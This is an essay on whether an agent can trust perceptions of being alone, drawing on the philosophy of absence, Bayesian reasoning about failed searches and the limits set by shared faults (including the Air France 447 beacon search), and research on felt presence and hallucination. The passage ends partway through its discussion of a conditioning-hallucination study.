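# Whether an agent should trust perceptions that say it is alone

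## What would it mean for a perception to say that an agent is alone?

An agent has perceptual evidence of being alone when it looks, listens or searches for others and finds nobody. This evidence can mislead the agent if a sense organ fails, a person is standing behind a curtain, or someone has arranged the scene to look empty. Philosophers and psychologists have approached the problem by studying how people notice that something is missing, whether anyone can know that other minds exist, and what an observer may infer from its own existence.

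A night guard walks through an office building, opens every door, shines a torch under the desks, listens on each landing, and finds nobody. The guard writes "building empty" in the log. But the guard only saw carpet, desks and chairs, and heard the hum of a refrigerator. None of these is the absence of a person, yet the entry seems reasonable. How reasonable it is depends on what "alone" means, how the guard could be wrong, and how anyone gets from seeing carpet and desks to concluding that nobody is there.

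### Three senses of "alone"

The guard's log entry means that nobody else is here now. Both "here" and "now" need limits, since someone may have entered a room after the guard left it five minutes ago. The evidence is local and ordinary: sights, sounds, a warm coffee cup, an alarm record, and an intact lock.

"Alone" can also mean that no other mind exists. An empty building is almost no evidence for that, because the guard has a family at home and a supervisor who telephones. A crowded building might not disprove it either, because the guard would see bodies and hear speech but could still doubt whether any experience goes with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, the difficulty comes from the radical difference between a person's access to their own experience and their access to everyone else's, and philosophers have no generally agreed solution.

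Metaphysical solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. Epistemological solipsism is the weaker view that one cannot know that any others do. Neither is the same as believing oneself to be the last person left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* gives the example of a sole survivor of a nuclear war, who might truly believe "I am the only mind which exists" without being a solipsist. The survivor came to that belief by looking around, and a voice on the radio could overturn it. A solipsist would treat the voice as part of their own experience, because for a solipsist "existence" means, as a matter of principle, one's own existence and that of one's own mental states.

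Finally, "alone" can mean that no other beings like us exist in the universe. "Like us" is loose and might mean anything from being intelligent to being able to build a radio telescope. The evidence includes what astronomers find when they search, what biologists learn about how easily life begins, and, on some contested views, the fact that the observer exists.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Humanity could be the only intelligent species in the universe even though billions of people have one another for company. If no other mind exists, then nobody else with a mind is in the building with the guard, but the guard being alone in the building doesn't imply that no other mind exists. To support a claim of being alone, the survivor needs to have looked much further than one building.

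### Four combinations and two errors

For each sense of "alone", how things are can differ from how they appear. Here are the combinations for the guard's question of whether anybody else is in the building now.

| | Nobody else is here | Somebody else is here |
|---|---|---|
| **The guard seems to be alone** | Correct: the rooms are empty and look it | Miss: a thief is crouching behind a cabinet |
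| **The guard seems to have company** | False alarm: a coat on a stand looks like a man | Correct: the guard sees the thief |

An agent can make two kinds of error about whether someone is there: a miss, which is failing to perceive someone who is present, and a false alarm, which is perceiving someone who is absent. A guard can reduce misses by treating every creak as a burglar, but he will raise more false alarms. An impression of being alone is wrong only when someone is there, so it can be a miss but not a false alarm.

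Seeming to be alone takes more than failing to notice anybody. A guard asleep in a chair notices nobody, but he has no impression that the building is empty. Varzi (2023), in *On Perceiving Absences*, distinguishes perceiving an absence from an absence of perceiving, and the guard's case is only the latter.

A perceiver can also miss something that is in plain view. *Experiences of Absence that Get the World Right* (Baker-Hytch 2025) describes Sally, whose cat Moggy nearly always sleeps on the sofa. One evening she looks straight at his spot and is surprised that it looks empty. Moggy is there, but in the dim light he looks exactly like one of the cushions. *Perceptual Experiences of (Depicted) Absence* (Voltolini 2024) mentions a similar case from Varzi, in which a person seems absent but is present in a disguise that nobody can see through.

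The table omits perceptions that are accurate by luck. In another of Baker-Hytch's cases, a thief takes an ornament from Bill's white bedroom wall during the night. Just before waking, Bill develops a blind spot in the middle of his vision that gives the impression of a plain white surface. When he wakes, the ornament's absence strikes him at once. He is right that it is gone, but the wall would have looked just as bare if it were still there. Baker-Hytch therefore requires that the things present cause an accurate experience of the place, in a way that could not easily have produced an inaccurate one. A guard who patrolled an empty building with eyes shut and ears plugged would be in Bill's position, right that nobody else was there but just as convinced if burglars were.

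Bill's blind spot is a hallucination in a broad sense, meaning an experience in which something seems present or absent but which the surroundings do not cause in the normal way. Many philosophers distinguish hallucinations from illusions. Ordóñez Angulo (2024) uses the example of someone who seems to see a white horse. The experience is an illusion if the person is seeing a black horse, and a hallucination if the person is seeing no object at all. An experience of absence can be wrong in the opposite way, as when a field looks empty but a horse is standing in it.

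Deception is misleading experience that another agent has arranged on purpose. Baker-Hytch imagines a burglar who is ready to put a convincing three-dimensional screen in front of a grandfather clock, so that the clock would seem to be gone from the hallway. The screen would deceive people whose eyesight was working normally, so deception doesn't require hallucination. Bill's blind spot is a hallucination that nobody arranged. The two can also occur together, as they would if a surgeon stimulated the guard's brain to make an occupied office look empty.

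*The illusion of absence* (Miralem, Karmakar and Forster, 2025) reports that small obstructions can create a compelling impression that the space behind them is empty, although the viewer has too little information to conclude that. *The illusion of absence in the arts of magic and photography* (Ekroll, Forster and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect as performers and artists use it. A narrow pillar in the lobby could mislead the guard by chance, and a burglar who knew about the effect could choose to stand behind it.

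The difference between failing eyes and deception matters because deception requires another mind, or at least one that existed when the trick was set up. Even Descartes's demon, an imagined spirit that feeds a thinker false experiences, would be a kind of company. An agent with failing eyes could still be alone in any of the three senses.

### Can anyone perceive an absence?

Philosophers dispute whether the guard perceives that nobody is there or only works it out. The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Sartre arrives a quarter of an hour late to meet Pierre, who is always punctual, looks around the café, and sees at once that Pierre is not there. The café is full of tables, mirrors and voices, and Pierre's absence is not one more thing among them. The question is much older than Sartre. The Indian Philosophy Blog's *Seeing absence* (2020) notes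 that Sanskrit writers in the Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā schools debated the knowledge of absence (*abhāva*) in seemingly the same terms as philosophers do now.

*Seeing absence* (Farennikova, 2013) makes the most developed case that people literally perceive absence. On the usual theories of vision, people see only what is present, so they should never see an absence. Yet someone who returns to a café table and finds their laptop gone does not seem to infer the loss. Farennikova explains this with a matching process. Expectation, memory or the setting calls up an image of the laptop in visual working memory, a template that may be quite sketchy. The visual system compares this template with the scene and finds no match. On this account, the mismatch is itself the experience of the laptop's absence, which feels like incongruity, rather than a clue from which the person concludes that the laptop is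 gone.

Several observations favour the view. The experience of absence is immediate, and infants and animals, who presumably do little explicit reasoning, can detect absences. The experience can also persist when the perceiver believes otherwise. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, the North Tower lost its electricity, and at night it looked missing from the skyline even to New Yorkers who knew it was still standing.

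Even if Farennikova is right, the guard sees less than the log entry records. On Farennikova's view, vision represents laptop-like appearances, not the property of being a laptop, so seeing that a laptop is absent means seeing that nothing there looks like one. By the same reasoning, the guard would see that nothing in the room looks like a person, which could be true even if a burglar were hiding under a dust sheet. And since nobody has a visual template for a mind, it is hard to see how the account could cover perceiving that no other mind exists.

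The main reply is that these are cases of judgement. The guard sees furniture and concludes that nobody is there. One advantage of this view is that it doesn't have to treat absences, which reflect no light, as causes of experiences. It also fits a comparison that Baker-Hytch draws. If the café customer had taken the laptop outside in a backpack, they would return to the same bare table and feel no shock, and it is hard to say what would *look* different.

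If the reply is a claim about belief, conjuring poses a problem for it. A customer who is told that the laptop is still on the table, hidden by a magician's mirrors, may believe this and still have the experience of a missing laptop. If that experience were a belief, the customer would consciously believe both that the laptop was gone and that it was not. Gow (2021), in *A new theory of absence experience*, accepts this objection and proposes that an absence experience is instead an "intellectual seeming", in which something strikes the person as being so, in thought and not in vision, whether or not they believe it. Baker-Hytch gives a mathematical example of such a seeming. It can still seem that any collection of objects must form a set, even to someone who knows Russell's paradox, which proves that this is false.

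Voltolini thinks Gow's account fits only some cases. Someone who has passed a no-smoking sign on every lower floor and finds none on the top floor merely realises that it is missing. But when an owner returns to a parked car and thieves have smashed its rear window, the car itself looks wrong to them.

Others treat the experience as a feeling. Martin and Dokic (2013), in *Seeing Absence or Absence of Seeing?*, identify it with surprise, which they count as neither perception nor belief. They imagine opening a row of boxes. The first ten each hold a red marble, and the eleventh holds either a green marble or nothing. Both outcomes are surprising, and Martin and Dokic argue that without the surprise, all that remains is the sight of a green marble or of the inside of a box. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Touching Voids*, replies with the example of an extracted tooth. For days afterward the tongue keeps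 finding the gap, and each time the missing tooth is unsettling but not surprising, because the patient was awake for the extraction.

Expected absences matter for the guard, who on most nights expects to find nobody. Farennikova holds that they work in the same way as unexpected ones. A person who knows that a colleague will miss a meeting still confirms it by projecting a template and finding no match. Cavedon-Taylor doubts this, because nothing about the colleague's empty chair feels incongruous, and the person could just be confirming a belief. Gow, in *Empty Space, Silence, and Absence*, adds that seeing an empty space is not enough to experience an absence. People have to think hard to name any objects that are missing from the air above their heads. So a guard strolling down an empty corridor may see it without experiencing anybody's absence. A guard who hears a footstep, shines a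 torch around to find who made it and sees nobody more plausibly does experience somebody's absence.

The psychologist Matan Mazor thinks the choice between perceiving and inferring is partly a false one, since perception itself involves inference from noisy signals. The important question is what knowledge the inference uses. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and suspects that there is none in the shop. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin, finds that it smells as it should, and becomes more confident. The mandarin shows that the shopper's nose works, and so that a durian would have been noticeable, though it carries no information about whether the shop has durians.

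A pure matching account has trouble with cases where the agent cannot see well. Mazor points out that if a waiter is standing in front of the café table, the view fails to match the template of a laptop on a table, yet the customer does not conclude that the laptop has gone. The same is true if the customer has left their glasses inside. Defenders can reply that the template changes with the conditions, but then something has to adjust it according to how well the customer can currently see. In laboratory detection tasks, people are typically slower and less confident when they report that nothing was there, and they often cannot tell whether they missed a faint target or correctly saw none.

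Baker-Hytch takes no side on whether absence experiences are perceptions, but observes that nearly everyone in the debate grants that they can be accurate or inaccurate. We can therefore ask how far to believe them, whether or not they are perceptions.

### Degrees of belief

Belief here comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. The guard's prior is the guard's credence that the building is empty before taking the search into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the search bears on the claim: it is the probability of finding nobody if the building is empty, divided by the probability of finding nobody if somebody is there. Bayes' rule combines the two, and is simplest in terms of odds, the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

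odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, the guard starts with a credence of 0.9 that the building is empty, which is odds of 9 to 1. When the building is empty, the guard raises a false alarm one time in ten and finds nobody the other nine. When an intruder is present, the guard misses him three times in ten. Finding nobody therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, which raises the odds to 27 to 1 and the credence to about 0.96.

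A security firm could replace the invented miss rate with a measured one by hiding colleagues in the building and counting how many the guard finds. Nobody knows how to run that test on the claim that no other mind exists, because then it is in doubt whether the colleagues have minds.

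## How strongly does finding nobody show that nobody is there?

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the saying against the argument that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any. Donald Rumsfeld used it as US Secretary of Defense, when United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If the saying is true, a guard who searches a building and finds nobody has learned nothing about whether it is empty.

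Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under conditions that many ordinary searches meet. The searcher must not already be certain of the answer, must be looking for a sign that is more probable if the thing is there than if it is not, and must take account of everything else they know. Unmarked snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. It stops being evidence if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, since the snow would then be unmarked either way. The searcher also has to look, because someone who never opens the curtains will see no tracks whether or not a bear came.

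The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a blog post quoted by Econlib, that a searcher's credence before a search is a weighted average of the credences they would have after each possible result. So if seeing a person would raise the guard's credence that someone is in the building, seeing nobody must lower it.

Finding nobody may not make it much less likely that somebody is there. Elliott Sober, a philosopher whom Stephens cites, studied this reasoning in debates about whether two species share an ancestor. Even if they do, and intermediate forms once lived, palaeontologists would probably find no intermediate fossils, because very few animals fossilise. Their failure to find one is therefore only weak evidence against a shared ancestor. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) make a similar point in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* about the textbook fallacy of believing a claim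 because nobody has disproved it. They regard the usual examples as weak arguments, not unsound ones. Stephens allows that Sagan and Rumsfeld may have meant only that a failed search doesn't *prove* that nothing is there, which is true.

Finding nobody is strong evidence only if the guard would probably have noticed anybody who was there. Mazor borrows a similar idea from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, who defines John as knowing whether something is true if he would know it if it were true, and he knows that he would. The guard's confidence should also depend on how precisely he knows what to look for. If the night cleaner always leaves a trolley by the lift, one glance at the lift is better evidence of whether the cleaner is there than a tour of three floors.

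The same condition applies when the guard relies on somebody else. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* develops the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of "epistemic coverage", which a source provides if it would have passed on any news. The guard can treat silence from the front desk as evidence that no visitor came in, but only if the receptionist would have phoned about one.

### The guard's numbers

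A more careful guard than the one in the earlier example might find nobody with probability 0.99 if the building is empty and 0.05 if someone is there. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 divided by 0.05, or 19.8.

If he starts with a credence of 0.5 that the building is empty, his odds rise from 1:1 to 19.8:1, and his credence rises to about 0.95.

Now suppose he makes the same patrol at eleven on a Tuesday morning, when the building is empty only one time in a hundred. His prior odds that it is empty are 1 to 99. Finding nobody multiplies those odds by 19.8, which gives 1 to 5, so his credence that the building is empty rises only to one in six. In 10,000 such mornings, the building is empty on 100, and he correctly finds nobody on 99 of them. It is occupied on the other 9,900, and he misses everyone on 495. So he finds nobody on 594 mornings, and the building is empty on 99 of those, or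 one in six.

The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the miss rate. Eliminating the guard's false alarms would raise the likelihood ratio only from 19.8 to 20, while halving his misses would double it. His report is much stronger evidence when he finds someone. That result has a probability of 0.95 if the building is occupied and 0.01 if it is empty, a ratio of 95 in favour of someone being there.

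### A ceiling on the evidence

Some misses happen because the agent's senses would have reported nobody whatever the facts. Imagine that the guard watches the lobby on a monitor, and the picture has frozen on an empty lobby. Call the probability of this kind of fault *e*. When somebody is in the lobby, the guard sees nobody at least that often, so the bottom of the likelihood ratio is at least *e*. The top is a probability and cannot exceed 1. It follows that

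likelihood ratio ≤ 1/*e*

If *e* is 0.01, the ratio cannot exceed 100. A ratio of 100 would raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.99, but the Tuesday prior of 0.01 only to about 0.5.

Vividness does not raise the limit on how strongly a perception can show that nobody is there. A guard watching a camera feed cannot tell from its sharpness whether the picture is live or frozen, because a frozen picture is just as sharp and well lit. A vivid impression of emptiness would be better evidence only if faulty equipment produced vivid impressions less often than working equipment did.

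### Ten looks at the same monitor

A guard who doubts one look can look again. How much the second look helps depends on whether his errors are independent, meaning that missing someone on the first look doesn't make him more likely to miss them on the second.

If ten searches are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each search has a 0.05 chance of missing a person who is there, the chance that all ten miss is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

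Suppose the overall numbers stay the same, but 0.01 of the 0.05 comes from the frozen picture, which affects every look. The rest comes from accidents that vary between looks, such as a visitor passing behind a pillar. The table compares the two cases, assuming that any visitor stays in the lobby throughout. The credences start from the Tuesday prior of 0.01.

| Looks, all finding nobody | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Credence that nobody is there | Likelihood ratio, shared fault | Credence that nobody is there |
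|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 0.17 | 19.8 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 392 | 0.80 | 84 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 7,762 | 0.99 | 96 | 0.49 |
| 10 | about 9 trillion | almost 1 | 90 | 0.48 |

With the shared fault, the guard gets most of the benefit from his second look and almost none after the third, and the ceiling stays at 100.

The likelihood ratio even falls slightly between three looks and ten. A guard watching a working monitor would mistake a shadow for a man about once in a hundred looks, which he would never do if the monitor were frozen. A very long run of looks without an alarm therefore starts to suggest that the monitor is frozen, and after 500 such looks the ratio would be down to about 1.6.

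*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a small chance of a shared error can make unanimous evidence less convincing as it accumulates. In one example, witnesses at an identity parade pick out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the police have run the parade badly, in which case each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain, and confidence begins to fall after the third. Gunn and colleagues assume that a bad parade misleads every witness equally, which they admit is a simplification.

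Their example from cryptography is closer to the guard's monitor. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should cut the risk to 1 in 2^128. But the test runs on a computer, and over a month a memory error has about a 2.6 in ten trillion chance of making the program pass every number. That is vastly larger than the risk the engineers were aiming for, and more rounds cannot reduce it.

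Searches for life on the planets of other stars could have a similar limit. *What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) considers astronomers who find no life on any planet they examine but think they misread 20% of them. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every misread planet has life, the astronomers' best estimate of the inhabited fraction can never fall below 0.2, however many planets they add. Looking at the wrong planets does less harm. If half of the planets are of the wrong kind, the astronomers can make up for it by observing twice as many.

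### The silent beacons of Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Each of its two recorders carried a beacon designed to give off sound under water. Searchers on two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, but a shared fault could have silenced both beacons.

French accident investigators later asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, which meant deciding how much weight to give the ships' failure to hear the beacons. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation. The analysts gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash, and the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The probability that the ships would have detected at least one beacon was then 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they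 always survived or failed together. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and settled on 0.77.

The wreck turned out to be inside the area the ships had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues think both beacons probably failed. If the beacons either both worked or both failed, there would be a one-in-five chance that both were dead, so *e* is 0.2. The likelihood ratio of the silence then could not have exceeded 5, however long the ships listened.

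The analysts were more suspicious of the air and surface search, which had gone on for almost six days before anyone found debris. They thought an effective search was unlikely to miss everything for so long, so they assigned a 0.7 probability that it had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know. With *e* at 0.7, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.4.

Because the AF 447 analysts doubted that the beacons were working, they drew a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas. In Stone (2014), *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, the lead analyst says that a single joint calculation would have been better than two maps. Each pass that detected no signal would then have raised the probability both that the wreck was elsewhere and that the beacons had failed.

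The guard can do the same with his monitor. If it shows an empty lobby once on a Tuesday morning, his credence that the picture has frozen should rise from 0.01 to about 0.17, and after ten such looks it should be about 0.53. He would then have more reason to think that the monitor is broken than that the lobby is empty.

### A second channel

After three looks at the monitor, the guard's credence that nobody is in the lobby is 0.49, and a fourth look would add nothing. Suppose he opens the lobby door and listens instead. His hearing is weak evidence by itself. He hears nobody 90% of the time when the lobby is empty and 30% of the time when it is occupied, so the likelihood ratio is only 3. But a frozen picture does not affect his hearing, so if he hears nobody, his credence rises to about 0.74.

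A second channel, such as listening, becomes more useful than another look at the monitor once the errors that vary from look to look have mostly cancelled out and only the fault that all the looks share remains. After only one look, a second look would have multiplied his odds by about 4.3, more than listening would have.

Philosophers of science have argued over a general version of this idea, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that evidence from independent sources confirms a claim more than repeated evidence from one source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in a model where an unreliable instrument gives random answers, because two matching reports from one instrument are some evidence that it isn't answering at random. Claveau (2013) showed that these exceptions disappear if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead, which better describes a frozen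 monitor. The thesis can still fail when sources are partly independent, but Claveau and Grenier note that this happens only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

Osimani and Landes found another exception in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, for sources that are biased but whose reports still depend on the truth. A sponsored drug trial may favour the drug but still distinguish good drugs from bad ones better than a noisy unsponsored trial. Two favourable results from the same set-up can then be stronger evidence than two from different set-ups. This exception doesn't apply to a guard's frozen picture, which stays the same whether or not anyone is there.

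Two channels can also fail together because of the person they are supposed to detect. A visitor asleep behind a pillar is both out of sight and quiet, and someone trying to hide will try to be both. The guard should multiply the two likelihood ratios only if a person he fails to see is no harder to hear than anyone else.

An easier remedy is to test the channel on something known to be there, as Mazor's shopper did by sniffing a mandarin. The guard can send a colleague to wave at the lobby camera. If the colleague appears on the monitor, the picture is not frozen, and that fault no longer limits the evidence. The Flight 447 searchers had such a test for their sonar, which picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, but they had none for the beacons. The test rules out only the faults it would reveal, so a camera that shows a waving colleague may still miss a person sitting in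 a dark corner.

### Where the prior comes from

The guard's credence moved from 0.95 to about 0.17 when only his prior changed, so he needs a reason for his prior. The most obvious source is a base rate, the proportion of similar occasions when the building was empty. He might take it from his own log, but it lists the building as empty whenever he missed someone, so it overstates how often the building is empty. Door badge records would be a better source.

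The guard also has to choose which occasions count as similar. The building may be empty on most nights but rarely on the night before a tax deadline. The setting can matter more than the average over all nights, and recent contact can matter more than either. If he spoke to a cleaner on the third floor five minutes ago, he should expect somebody to be there, but a conversation from six hours ago is much weaker evidence.

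Stone and colleagues built their prior for the wreck from similar information. The aircraft last sent its position at about ten past two in the morning and fell silent about four minutes later, so investigators calculated that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles further. For a base rate, the analysts used nine earlier accidents in which crews had lost control at cruising altitude, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. They also ran the winds and currents backwards from the positions where searchers had recovered bodies. They then combined three maps, giving a weight of 0.35 to one that spread the probability evenly over the 40-mile circle, 0.35 to one based on the earlier accidents, and 0.3 to one based on the drift. They chose these weights by judgement after talking to the investigators.

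The statistician A. H. Welsh suggested that data from nine similar crashes cast doubt on the need for subjective probabilities. Stone replied that the analysts could not reasonably have produced their map without such probabilities. That seems right, because somebody had to decide that the nine crashes were similar enough and how much weight to give them relative to the evidence from the drift of the bodies. The guard makes the same kind of judgement when he treats a Tuesday in August as an ordinary Tuesday.

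Sometimes there is no base rate to start from. Astronomers know of only one inhabited planet, and because they live on it, it is a doubtful guide to how common such planets are. Angerhausen and colleagues consider it rather optimistic to treat every possible fraction of inhabited planets as equally likely, because that prior gives a lot of weight to life being common. They therefore compare five priors, from optimistic to extremely pessimistic, and calculate how a search that found no life would change each one.

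With enough evidence, the choice of prior matters less. After about 40 perfect observations that find no life, all five priors put the inhabited fraction below 15% with 99.9% confidence. Small searches set much weaker limits. A proposed space telescope called LIFE might examine only six suitable planets in its basic version, and if none had life, one of the more neutral priors would only put the fraction below 57%.

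Finding no life on 40 planets would not settle whether we are alone in the universe. By the same formulas, the best estimate of the fraction of planets that are inhabited would then be about one in 42 if every fraction was equally likely at the start, and about one in 8,000 on the most pessimistic prior. Both are below 0.15, but the first is about 190 times the second.

If a shared fault limits the evidence, looking more often also cannot make the prior irrelevant. When the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*e*, an agent whose prior credence in being alone is below *e* can barely get past a half, however often it looks. So an agent without a base rate can still compare how likely it thought it was to be alone with how likely it thought its senses were to report nobody even if somebody were there. If being alone seemed much less likely, finding nobody should leave it more confident that its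 senses are wrong than that it is alone.

The agent has no record of similar cases from which to take a base rate for the claim that no other mind exists. Some philosophers try to get a prior from the bare fact that the agent exists, but this raises its own difficulties. Without a prior, the agent can say how strongly the evidence should shift its credence, but not what its final credence should be.

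## How do human senses go wrong about the presence of others?

The guard's error rates in the last section were invented. Psychologists have measured real error rates, but seldom for a question as simple as whether a building is empty. Their research on people who are alone is mostly about false alarms, and their research on misses is mostly about people busy with something else, so the two kinds of error are hard to compare.

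### A fourth man on South Georgia

In May 1916 Ernest Shackleton, Frank Worsley and Tom Crean crossed the mountains of South Georgia to fetch help for their stranded crew. Shackleton later wrote that he had often felt there were four of them. He said nothing about it until Worsley mentioned the same feeling, and then Crean admitted to it too. Joshua Slocum, sailing alone in the Atlantic in 1895, fell ill and saw a stranger at the helm who said he was the pilot of the *Pinta*, one of Columbus's ships.

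Slocum saw and heard his visitor, but Shackleton only sensed his. Psychologists call Shackleton's kind of experience a felt presence, the feeling that somebody is close by without any clear sight or sound of them.

Stories like these show that felt presences happen, but not how often, because travellers who felt nobody beside them had no such experience to write about. Crean mentioned the feeling only after Worsley had, and Shackleton's book came out three years after the march.

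In *Varieties of felt presence?*, Alderson-Day, Moseley and colleagues (2023) gave the same online questionnaires to 75 members of the public, including people who hear voices, 47 people with spiritual or spiritualist beliefs, and 84 people who took part in solo, endurance or extreme sports, including divers, mountain climbers and sailors. One racer with hypothermia had decided to give up and sleep when "something" told them to open their eyes. They saw a light and made it to the finish. Another person felt watched in old mines, usually when alone or at the back of a group.

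A general tendency to hallucinate, which the researchers measured by asking about other odd experiences of sight and hearing, was the only trait that predicted felt presence in all three groups. Alderson-Day and colleagues conclude that felt presence may just be another kind of hallucination. We can't use their surveys to estimate how often lone climbers feel a presence, because people who had felt one were probably more likely to take part. Even so, only 47 of the 84 athletes described an experience.

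People feel presences in everyday life as well as on mountains. *The experience of felt presence in a general population sample* covers 165 people who had felt one in the past month. For 72% of them it happened no more than once a month, and for 6% daily or all the time. According to *Felt presence and its determinants in young adults*, people also report presences when they are lonely or sleeping badly, and in grief the experience is common and often welcome. One person surveyed by Alderson-Day and colleagues woke up certain that an ex-boyfriend who had died was standing in the middle of the room, although nobody was visible.

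In cases like that one, the feeling of a presence was mistaken but the person's view of an empty room was correct. Another respondent described being certain that a presence was there and equally certain, from looking, that there was nothing to see. In the first survey, half of the participants placed the presence behind them, where they couldn't see without turning round. A felt presence is therefore a poor reason for the guard to distrust his view of an empty office, though it may be a good reason to look behind him.

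### A touch half a second late

In 2006 surgeons in Geneva were preparing to remove part of a woman's brain to treat her epilepsy. A team under the neurologist Olaf Blanke stimulated her brain electrically to find the areas the surgeons had to spare. Whenever they stimulated one spot, she felt a man behind her. He seemed to lie down when she lay down and sit when she sat (Yong, 2014, *It’s Behind You! Robot Creates Feeling of Ghostly Presence*). She didn't believe the doctors when they told her he wasn't real.

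Because the shadow copied her, Blanke suspected that she was feeling her own body in the wrong place. His group tested the idea on healthy people in *Neurological and robot-controlled induction of an apparition* (2014). Each volunteer put a finger into a device in front of them and moved it about, while a robot behind them made the same movements against their back. When the touch came immediately, volunteers felt as if they were stroking their own back. When it came half a second late, five of them felt that someone was standing behind them and touching them, even though they had all seen the robot.

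The group also asked volunteers to imagine throwing a ball at the opposite wall and to hold down a button for as long as the ball was in the air. Those who had felt a presence held the button longer, as if they thought they were standing further back from the wall.

Five people is a small sample, and volunteers may say what they think an experimenter wants to hear. *Numerosity estimation of virtual humans as a digital-robotic marker for hallucinations* (Albert, Potheegadoo and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 healthy people with the robot and added a task that was harder to fake. Average ratings of felt presence rose from 1.50 without the delay to 2.29 with it, although people varied a lot in both conditions. After each half-minute with the robot, the volunteers saw a virtual room for a fifth of a second and guessed how many people were in it. There were always between five and eight. They tended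 to guess too high even without the delay, and guessed slightly higher with it. The delay didn't raise their guesses when the room contained objects instead of people.

Albert and colleagues then gave a version of the counting test to 170 people with Parkinson's disease, who did it at home without a robot. Patients whose illness made them feel presences overcounted people more than patients without hallucinations did. Neither experiment included an empty room, so someone who sees seven people when there are six might still correctly see that a room is empty.

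Blanke thinks the same mismatch could explain the climbers' companions. An exhausted climber, short of oxygen and seeing only white and grey, walks for hours, and the climber's movements may stop matching what the climber feels. Nobody had tested this when he suggested it. If he is right, the climber has detected a real body and is wrong only about whose it is. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* develops this idea as an alternative to theories that people are too quick to detect others.

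### Seclusion and darkness

A climber in a white-out has little to see and little human company. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) tried to separate the effects of these two losses in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*. They questioned 18 people who were prone to hallucinations and 18 who were not in ordinary conditions, in a secluded office, and in a setting without light or sound. Both groups reported slightly more perceptual distortion in the office than in ordinary conditions, and more still without light and sound, where the increase was larger for the hallucination-prone group.

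So being shut away had a small effect, and losing sights and sounds added to it. A later experiment, *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, also found that proneness to hallucinations best predicted who would have odd experiences. The hallucination-prone people were more suggestible too, but suggestibility didn't predict what they reported, which is some evidence that their perception really changed.

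These experiments were short, and they counted perceptual distortions of all kinds, not just imagined people. Prisoners in solitary confinement have reported hearing voices after much longer isolation. But some were ill before they went in, and prisoners in solitary can also lose sleep, exercise and daylight, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from being alone.

### A tone that nobody played

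Expectation can also produce false alarms. The clearest demonstration comes from Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They recruited 59 people in four groups:

- 15 people with a psychotic illness who heard voices
- 14 people with a psychotic illness who did not hear voices
- 15 people who heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness
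- 15 people with neither voices nor an illness

Scientific American calls the people in the third group psychics, and they gave their voices a supernatural explanation.

Powers and colleagues first found the faintest tone each person could reliably hear over background noise. Then they showed each person a checkerboard 360 times. In the early trials, a tone at that level usually came with the checkerboard, so people learned to expect one. Later, the tone was more and more often too faint to hear reliably, or absent. Each time, people pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone, and held the button down longer if they were more confident.

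All four groups sometimes reported a tone that nobody had played, but the two voice-hearing groups did so more often and more confidently than the other two. PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That’s Teaching Scientists About Perception* says they were five times more likely to do so. The text of the original paper doesn't give that figure, only a statistical test showing that chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. Undark (2025) gives rates of up to 35% for voice hearers and 5 to 10% for the others, which makes the ratio at most 3.5 to 7. Fivefold is a fair summary, but it comes from 30 voice hearers and 29 other people.

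Brain scans suggest that at least some of the people who reported an absent tone heard it, rather than guessing that it must have been there. The areas that respond to a real tone were more active when people reported an absent one than when they correctly said there was none. Powers and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to expectation compared with what reached their ears. Voice hearers gave expectation more weight. A simpler analysis gave less clear results, because voice hearers needed less evidence before saying yes but were also worse at telling a tone from noise.

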